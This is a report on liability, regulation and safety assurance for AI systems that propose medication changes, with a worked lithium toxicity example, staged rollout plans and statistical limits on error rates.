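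FDA's fourth test strengthens that argument. To win the exemption, a developer describes the clinician as an independent reviewer who does not rely mainly on the software, and after an accident the developer can use the same description to blame the clinician. The argument would be much weaker for an opaque product or for an agent that dealt directly with the patient.

FDA clearance doesn't necessarily protect a developer from lawsuits. The Supreme Court has held that FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state-law claims, but the quicker 510(k) route, which UpDoc used, generally does not. An injured patient can also still sue when a state has promised not to enforce its licensing rules. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk". A doctor or pharmacy working with the company would want that commitment in a contract.

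EU rules are about to become more favourable to patients under a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect that the evidence shows to be likely. The UK still relies on a 1987 law written mainly for physical goods, and it is unclear how far that law covers stand-alone software.

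### Does a signature shift the blame?

Many clinicians fear that their signature will make them responsible for errors they had no realistic chance of catching. When a hospital allows 36 seconds for each approval, doctors sign every order but do little checking. If a doctor misses a dangerous phenytoin increase, lack of time is a weak defence, because a court can say that the doctor should have refused to sign. The lack of time is stronger evidence against the hospital, because it set the pace.

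In many US states, a jury can divide responsibility among the defendants. Suppose it assigns 20% to the doctor, 50% to the hospital and 30% to the developer, and awards the patient $1 million. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the doctor or an insurer owes $200,000. Some states let the patient collect the full $1 million from any one defendant, which must then try to recover the others' shares from them.

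The doctor should have a good defence when no reasonable check would have found the error, for example when software overestimates how quickly a patient clears vancomycin. But the patient may then have to prove a case against the hospital or developer, which is usually slower and more expensive than suing the doctor named on the order.

Signing an approval does not legally transfer all liability to the clinician, but it does make the clinician the easiest person to blame. An approval gate log that records what the screen displayed, how long the case was open and how many others were waiting could help a court decide whether the clinician had a fair chance to check the recommendation. The same log could count against a clinician who had plenty of time but approved the order in four seconds.

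Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups told FDA that developers should carry more of the liability because a tool's makers are best placed to evaluate it. FDA can demand better evidence and clearer warnings from developers, but it doesn't decide malpractice cases. Any change in how liability is divided would have to come from state courts and legislatures.

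### What prescribers think

In *The Clinician's Veto*, a survey from June 2026, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues asked 136 US clinicians about AI that issues prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one. Three-quarters of the respondents were doctors, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners.

| Type of prescription | Support for non-complex patients | Support for medically complex patients |
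|---|---|---|
| Refill of a low-risk drug | 23.5% | 14% |
| Refill of a high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription, low or high risk | 5% or less | 5% or less |

Although 86% of these clinicians already used AI at work, fewer than one in four were in favour even for the easiest case.

Of the respondents, 67.4% said they would not permit AI prescribing unless the system passed cases to a clinician when its confidence fell below a set threshold. That safeguard needs calibrated confidence, meaning that when the system reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. Respondents compared agents with one that had no escalation, using a five-point scale where higher meant safer. They gave a calibrated agent 3.71 and an uncalibrated one 2.06, so they evidently thought an unreliable confidence score was worse than none. Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to set the threshold.

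They also wanted the screen to change with the kind of uncertainty. When the evidence supported several treatments, 71% preferred to see the competing options. When the AI had seen too few similar patients, only 36.9% did, and 46.9% wanted the patient's data with no recommendation. This fits the evidence on automation bias, because withholding a recommendation prevents clinicians from relying on it.

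The survey then described a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug the AI had prescribed. In all four versions of the story, respondents assigned more responsibility to organisations than to individuals. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and a clinician had reviewed the case and agreed with it. LaRocco and colleagues suggest that clinicians accept more responsibility when the system reports its uncertainty. But those versions also added the clinician's agreement, so either the low confidence or the agreement could explain the smaller gap. Rating a fictional clinician's responsibility is also different from accepting liability yourself. One respondent wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

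Most respondents worked in a single university-linked hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues accept that people with strong objections may have been more likely to reply. The percentages may therefore not hold for US prescribers generally. The survey also measured opinions, which would not bind a court.

### Where a person must approve, and whether NTI drugs get special treatment

| Rule | Does a person have to approve the drug change? |
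|---|---|
| US, EU and UK prescribing law | Yes, a qualified professional has to authorise the prescription |
| US rules on electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs | Yes, and only the registered prescriber can sign |
| FDA's decision-support exemption | Not in so many words, but the software must leave the decision to a professional |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 for devices | No, but people must be able to override and stop the system |
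| EU and UK data protection law | Often, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies |

Prescribing law doesn't always require a new approval for each dose. A doctor can authorise a plan that someone else carries out, as in pharmacist-run warfarin clinics. Utah's later phases would extend this arrangement to an AI.

The US rules on controlled drugs, such as opioids, come closest to a legal approval gate. A prescriber's assistant may enter the prescription, but the prescriber must personally sign it using two forms of identification, such as a password and a security token. Two people must also take part in giving a prescriber permission to sign, which is a form of dual control. These rules are meant to prevent fraud and diversion. A signature identifies the prescriber but doesn't prove that they checked the dose.

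Careless approval is most likely to be challenged under data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and under UK law the test is whether a person was meaningfully involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A patient could argue by analogy that a doctor who signs everything the AI proposes is not really making the decision. That case was about loans, though, so the argument is untested for prescriptions.

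None of these rules requires extra approval for an AI-recommended change specifically because the drug has a narrow therapeutic index. EU device law partly accounts for this risk by putting software in a higher class when a wrong decision could kill. In FDA's digoxin examples, how the software is regulated depends on the kind of advice and its urgency, not on the drug's narrow therapeutic index.

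The nearest rule is in North Carolina's pharmacy law and does not concern AI. Before refilling a prescription for a narrow-therapeutic-index drug with another manufacturer's version, the pharmacist must notify the prescriber and get documented consent from both the prescriber and the patient. Switching a patient's brand of warfarin in that state therefore requires specific approval, while changing the dose on an AI's recommendation requires only the ordinary prescription.

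## How can a developer or hospital show that the system is safe enough?

The law does not specify how much checking a lithium or warfarin change needs, so developers and hospitals have to justify their own choice. They can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For renewals of common drugs, a busy service can collect the evidence within months. Rare changes to narrow-therapeutic-index drugs seldom produce enough live cases, so the argument has to rely on fixed limits, tests with planted errors and a clinician's approval.

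### What goes into a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, dates the first formal ones to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The argument covers one use in one setting, and the developer keeps it up to date from the first design until the system goes out of use. For an AI that drafts lithium dose changes, the parts might be:

| Part | Example |
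|---|---|
| Claim | At this clinic, dose changes that the AI drafts and a psychiatrist approves cause no more serious harm than the clinic's usual prescribing |
| Argument | The AI could cause harm by using old results, missing an interaction or misstating a dose; the clinic has controls for each, and the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Evidence | Tests on past cases, reviewers' results on planted errors, and the share of patients who have a blood test on time after a change |
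| Limits of use | Adults who are not pregnant, have stable kidney function and take one named brand of lithium |

The Specialist Pharmacy Service, which advises the NHS on medicines, warns that the body absorbs different brands of lithium very differently, and that switching brands needs the same precautions as starting treatment. Good results with one brand therefore don't show that the system can safely handle a switch to another. Another weakness of the example claim is that few clinics know how often their usual prescribing causes serious harm.

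People who write a safety case can end up defending what they already believe. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that its safety case had been prepared under a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. A hospital can reduce that risk by asking someone outside the project to look for flaws in the argument.

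### Standards for managing the risks

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates and reduces each risk, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale. To reduce a risk, the manufacturer should first try to design the hazard out, then add protection, and rely on warnings last. For AI prescribing, giving the AI an account that cannot create orders is a design measure, a dose limit is protection, and a note for the clinician to check kidney function is a warning. The standard doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so the manufacturer has to set and defend its own threshold.

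England has two further standards for health software: DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that uses the product. Both are necessary because a manufacturer may know how often its software misreads a result but not whether a particular hospital has a psychiatrist on call on Sundays. Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer and keeps a hazard log, which records every known hazard, its controls and the evidence for them. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer's work can include running hazard workshops and judging whether the evidence shows a risk is under control.

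The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow standards to bind both those bodies and IT suppliers, and future revisions will probably use these powers. All 11 of the review's focus groups wanted to keep mandatory standards, and all identified gaps, including the governance of AI. The public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

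In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) argues that both standards assume software that always gives the same output for the same input. They don't define what evidence a developer should provide about how an AI model reaches its answers or how its performance drifts as patients and data change. Gigiu proposes adding explanations of the model's behaviour to the hazard log and safety case, and illustrates this with a simulated sepsis warning system. Such explanations could help a safety officer notice that a lithium model barely uses kidney results, but would be less useful for detecting an old result, which can influence the model as much as a new one. Doctors in the sepsis experiments also gained little from explanations, so a safety case shouldn't count explanations as a way of catching errors unless tests show that they work.

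For the machine-learning part of a system, NHS guidance recommends AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For lithium, the team would start from the hazard of relying on an old kidney result and require that the AI never propose a dose increase without a recent one. It would then check that its data included patients whose kidneys had deteriorated, train the model, test it against the requirement, and confirm that the hospital's live laboratory feed supplied the correct dates for kidney results.

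NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds that clinicians should help identify the hazards, because engineers alone are unlikely to find them all. It also warns that a model with high average accuracy may still fail on rare conditions. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) assessed the method for healthcare. The reviewers came from NHS Digital, the University of York and two healthcare AI companies, so they were not entirely independent of the method's developers.

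### A worked case for sepsis treatment

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis. The researchers defined four decisions that would usually be dangerous and used past records to count how often intensive care clinicians had made them.

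| Dangerous decision | How often clinicians made it when the situation arose |
|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite very low blood pressure | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 37.4% |

Clinicians made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records (2.2%). The AI Clinician would have done so 20,079 times. Retraining it with a penalty for each dangerous decision reduced the number to 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

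The retrained system did better than the clinicians, but it still chose a dangerous option at 1.9% of the points. Penalties make a bad decision less likely, while a fixed limit outside the model could block all four kinds of dangerous decision. But blocking them all would sometimes be wrong. Festor and colleagues note that some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, and that doctors may have deliberately left low pressure untreated in dying patients. A safe system would need both the limit and a clinician who can make exceptions.

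The study covers only part of a safety case. The researchers did not test the AI on live patients or measure whether avoiding these decisions improved survival. The later London simulation provides some of the missing evidence about the people who would check the AI.

### One hazard from cause to control: lithium and an old kidney result

All the lithium a patient takes leaves the body in urine, as *Hemodialysis Treatment for Patients with Lithium Poisoning* explains, so it builds up when the kidneys slow down. If lithium clearance falls in proportion to kidney filtration, which is a fair approximation, then:

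new level = old level × (new dose / old dose) × (old filtration rate / new filtration rate)

Suppose a 58-year-old woman takes 800 mg of lithium carbonate a day. Her lithium level was 0.6 mmol/L ten weeks ago, and her kidney filtration rate was 80 mL/min five months ago. She has since had a stomach illness and taken supermarket ibuprofen for back pain, and her filtration rate has fallen to 40 mL/min. Her depression returns, and the AI proposes raising her dose to 1,000 mg a day.

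The AI predicts a level of 0.75 from the results on record. But her level has already risen to 1.2 on the old dose, and the new dose would raise it to 1.5, roughly where the Specialist Pharmacy Service says toxicity begins.

Neither of her tests is overdue. ELFT's *Protocol for the Safe Use of Lithium* (2024), from an NHS trust in London, cites national guidance to test kidney function at least every six months and lithium at least every three months once levels are stable. Those intervals are for patients whose treatment isn't changing, so a screen that displayed "monitoring up to date" would be accurate but dangerously misleading. ELFT also reports that audits have found inadequate monitoring, so many real patients' results will be older than hers.

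The clinic could use the following controls. The seven-day rule, the 25% threshold and the ten-day supply are illustrative.

| Control | How it could fail | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software blocks an increase without a lithium level and kidney test from the past seven days | It reads the date the laboratory filed the result instead of the date of the blood sample | It blocks every planted old result, including results filed late |
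| AI asks about vomiting, diarrhoea, painkillers and other new medicines | She doesn't think of ibuprofen as a medicine | Pharmacists interview a sample of patients and compare the answers |
| Software blocks an increase if filtration is below 45 mL/min or has fallen by 25% | It can't read one laboratory's format | Tests with every format the hospital receives |
| Psychiatrist approves the change with the values and dates on screen | The psychiatrist approves without reading them | Detection rate for planted proposals with old or worsening results |
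| Clinic tests lithium after 5 to 7 days and supplies only ten days' tablets until the result arrives | She misses the test, or takes a dose just before it | Share of patients tested on time, with a correctly timed sample |
| Clinic tells her the signs of poisoning and whom to ring | Poisoning makes her too confused to ring | Calls to a sample of patients a week later to check what they remember |

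The timing of the follow-up test comes from Right Decisions' *lithium drug specific monitoring document* (2026), published on a Scottish NHS guidance site. The same site's *Impaired renal function & lithium* recommends referring patients to a kidney specialist if their kidney filtration rate falls rapidly below 45.

The follow-up test should work well in this case. Halving her kidney function roughly doubles lithium's half-life, from about one day to two. Six days after the increase, her level would have risen seven-eighths of the way from 1.2 to 1.5, to about 1.46. A test before the increase would be better, because it would show her level of 1.2 and the clinic would cut the dose.

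A rough calculation can estimate the remaining risk. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 proposed dose increases are for patients with a serious, unnoticed fall in kidney function. If the software blocks 95% of those 200, ten reach the psychiatrists. If the psychiatrists catch half of the ten and the follow-up test catches 80% of the remaining five, one patient is left with an undetected toxic level.

That calculation assumes the controls fail independently. If the ten got through because the software used the wrong date, the psychiatrists would see the same wrong date and might catch none of them. The follow-up test would then miss two patients. The safety case should use the higher figure unless tests show that psychiatrists notice the problem some other way.

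Even a perfect approval leaves some risk, because a patient's kidneys might deteriorate the week after a normal test. Someone at the hospital has to decide whether that risk is acceptable and sign for the decision in the hazard log.

The hospital would struggle to judge the AI by counting poisonings. *Prolonged Impaired Consciousness and Periodic Sharp Wave Complexes on Electroencephalogram*, a case report, cites a rate of about one moderate-to-severe lithium poisoning per 100 patient-years. A clinic with 300 lithium patients would expect about three a year even without the AI, and it could not distinguish one extra case every two years from chance. The clinic will learn sooner by checking the safety controls, for example by counting how many patients missed the follow-up test.

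### What a clean trial run proves

If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving for it gives a simple rule:

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication. When no such event has occurred, dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate. The rule works for more than about 30 cases. Utah's first review phase covers 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs. If a group had no serious errors, its true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or three in every 250. After 1,000 prescriptions with no serious errors, it could still be as high as 0.3%.

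These limits hold only if reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch a share *d*, the limit becomes 3 / (*n* × *d*).

| Cases with no serious error found | Reviewers catch all errors | Reviewers catch 83% | Reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.36% | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.012% | 0.02% |

The 83% detection rate is for extreme doses in the sepsis simulation, so 50% may be more realistic for plausible errors. If a fact is missing from the record and no reviewer could know it, *d* is zero for the resulting errors, and no number of cases in which reviewers find no error can put an upper limit on how often they occur.

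The rule also applies only when no errors have been observed. One serious error in *n* cases raises the upper limit to about 4.7 / *n*. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against multiplying several of these limits together, because the result is more pessimistic than a 95% limit. A developer who multiplied the upper limit for AI errors by the upper limit for reviewers' misses would overstate the risk.

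Very low published error rates need the same scrutiny. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports on Polaris, a Hippocratic AI system that talks to patients by phone. The company's audits of live calls put Polaris's medication error rate at 0.01%, compared with 10.9% for GPT-4o. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 0.01%, auditors would have to check about 30,000 relevant cases and find no errors, without overlooking any. Polaris has handled more than ten million calls, so there are enough cases to check, but the safety case would also need evidence of how many errors the auditors miss. A low error rate in conversations about medicines also does not show that a system can safely change a patient's medicines.

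Good results for common drugs are weak evidence that the system is safe for rarely used ones. In a run of 1,000 cases, perhaps ten are lithium changes. If all ten go well, the upper limit on the error rate for lithium is still about 26%, by the exact formula. Probably none of the ten patients had a sudden fall in kidney function, so the run would not have tested the most important hazard. A clinic that made five lithium increases a week would need 60 weeks to collect 300, and 300 cases without an error would lower the limit only to 1%. Planted cases can partly make up for this. A developer can write 300 lithium cases with old, missing or worsening kidney results and run them in a day, although they will test only the problems the developer thought of.

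### Staged testing

Most healthcare agents have had little testing outside the laboratory. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* found 103 studies that relied mainly on benchmarks, 38 that used simulations and 30 that used past clinical data, but only six pilot deployments.

A hospital can introduce a prescribing agent in four stages, treating each group of drugs separately and writing down the pass marks before it starts.

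| Stage | What happens | Move on when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | The AI works through old records, and experts judge each case before seeing its answer | The fixed rules stop every planted dangerous proposal, and error rates are acceptable in every patient group | A dangerous proposal gets past the rules; fix the fault and test on new cases |
| Silent running | The AI drafts changes for current patients, but their clinicians do not see them | Live data arrive complete and on time, and the AI does about as well as it did on past cases | Accuracy drops, or many patients fall outside the limits of use |
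| Approval of every case | A clinician decides on each proposal before it takes effect | There are enough clean cases for that drug, reviewers catch most planted errors, and waiting has not harmed patients | A serious error reaches a patient, reviewers miss too many planted errors, or the queue grows faster than they can clear it |
| Limited sampling | The software issues low-risk changes, and clinicians check a sample afterwards | This is the last stage, and the hospital reviews it regularly | There is one serious error, a new model version or a gap in monitoring; approval of every case resumes for that drug |

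Retesting on new cases matters because a developer can fix the particular cases that failed without fixing the cause.

Silent running can expose faults that tests on past records miss. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes a study by Kwong and colleagues that measured how well a model separated patients with a condition from those without it. The measure, AUROC, is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for guessing. The model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 in its first silent trial, so going straight to live use would have given clinicians advice no better than guessing. After the researchers fixed the problems, it scored 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

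*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends keeping the model unchanged during this stage. The team should measure missing data, delays, accuracy in each patient group, and how often patients fall outside what the AI can handle. The hospital also has to decide what to do if the hidden AI flags a danger the clinician has missed. A pharmacist outside the treating team could read the drafts each day and step in when necessary, recording each intervention so it doesn't distort the results. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports that there is no formal guidance for running silent trials in healthcare, so hospitals will have to write their own rules.

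The antiarrhythmic paper also calls for a randomised trial against conventional prescribing before routine use. A hospital could run one during the approval stage by giving the AI's drafts to half its clinics.

Lithium, digoxin and similar drugs should normally stay at the third stage. A hospital is unlikely to collect enough error-free cases with these drugs to justify moving to the next stage, and an audit after the drug change may come too late for the patient. Random sampling also misses most rare errors, so the hospital needs other triggers for returning to an earlier stage, such as an abnormal blood result soon after an AI-proposed change.

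### What to measure once the system is live

| Measure | How to collect it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Experts audit cases that the AI did not escalate | Escalated cases reveal nothing about the ones it missed |
| Wrong approvals | Experts judge approved changes before seeing the approver's decision | Auditors who see the approval first may simply agree with it |
| Time to approval | Share of requests that pass their deadline | A short median can hide a few dangerous waits |
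| Harm from delay | Missed doses, relapses and admissions while a request is waiting | Staff may blame the illness and never link it to the queue |
| Results by patient group | All of the above by age, kidney function, number of medicines, language and ethnicity | Small groups give unstable figures |

Audit results are often less precise than they look. Suppose the AI escalates 280 of 1,000 cases in a month, and experts audit 72 of the other 720. If they find one that the AI should have escalated, the best estimate is 10 missed escalations that month, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 54. Combining several months of audits would narrow the range, provided the software stayed the same.

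An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group of patients. If 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, the overall rate is 2%. But if 50 of the proposals were for patients with kidney disease and five of those were wrong, the rate is 10% for them and 1.6% for everyone else. The hospital could then rule out using the system for patients with kidney disease while the developer looks for the cause.

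### When the model changes

A safety case covers only the version the hospital tested. If the developer switches to a newer language model after 1,000 clean cases, those cases no longer support an upper limit of 0.3% on the error rate of the system in use. Changes to the prompt, the drug rules or the laboratory feed can matter as much as a new model. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice before any of these changes, even when the model runs on another company's servers.

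Some updates can be tested without repeating the full evaluation. The hospital can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 stored cases. If their recommendations differ in 30, experts can concentrate on those 30. This is quick, but it won't reveal errors that both versions make. Because a language model may give different answers to the same case, each version should run several times. The new version can then run alongside the old one, without showing its recommendations to clinicians, before it replaces it. For NTI drugs, every update test should include the planted cases.

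A model's performance can also decline when nobody has changed it, for example because a laboratory adopts a new creatinine test or a clinic begins treating much older patients. NHS Digital advises the manufacturer and the hospital to agree in advance who will watch for this, since a gradual decline is hard to notice. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in practice.

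### Incidents and downtime

When a serious error occurs, the hospital should first find out whether other patients are affected. Unlike a tired doctor who misreads one kidney result, faulty software may misread the same kind of result for every patient. If the AI used an old result for one lithium patient, staff can search the approval log for every recent lithium change by the same software version, contact those patients and suspend that function until the developer finds the cause. They should then add the failure to the hazard log and to the planted cases for future tests.

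Near misses belong in the same system, because an error that one psychiatrist catches could get past another. Voluntary reports alone will not give an error rate, because staff report only a small share of incidents and the reports don't show how many changes went well. The manufacturer also needs to hear about faults quickly, since other hospitals may be running the same version.

The fallback plan has to cover partial failures as well as a complete outage. If only the AI is down, clinicians can prescribe as usual. If the rule checks fail, the AI's proposals should stay blocked even though the AI appears to be working. In either case, someone has to take over the waiting requests, starting with urgent ones such as those for Parkinson's medicines.

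The hospital also needs enough people to carry out the plan. If it handles 200 changes a day and each takes ten minutes without the AI, a one-day outage creates about 33 hours of work. A hospital that has reduced its prescribing staff because the AI drafts most changes may not have enough people to do that work. The hospital could discover such a shortage in advance by rehearsing an outage. When the system comes back, the software should cancel every proposal and unused approval from before the outage and run its checks again, because doctors may have changed the same drugs on paper during the outage.
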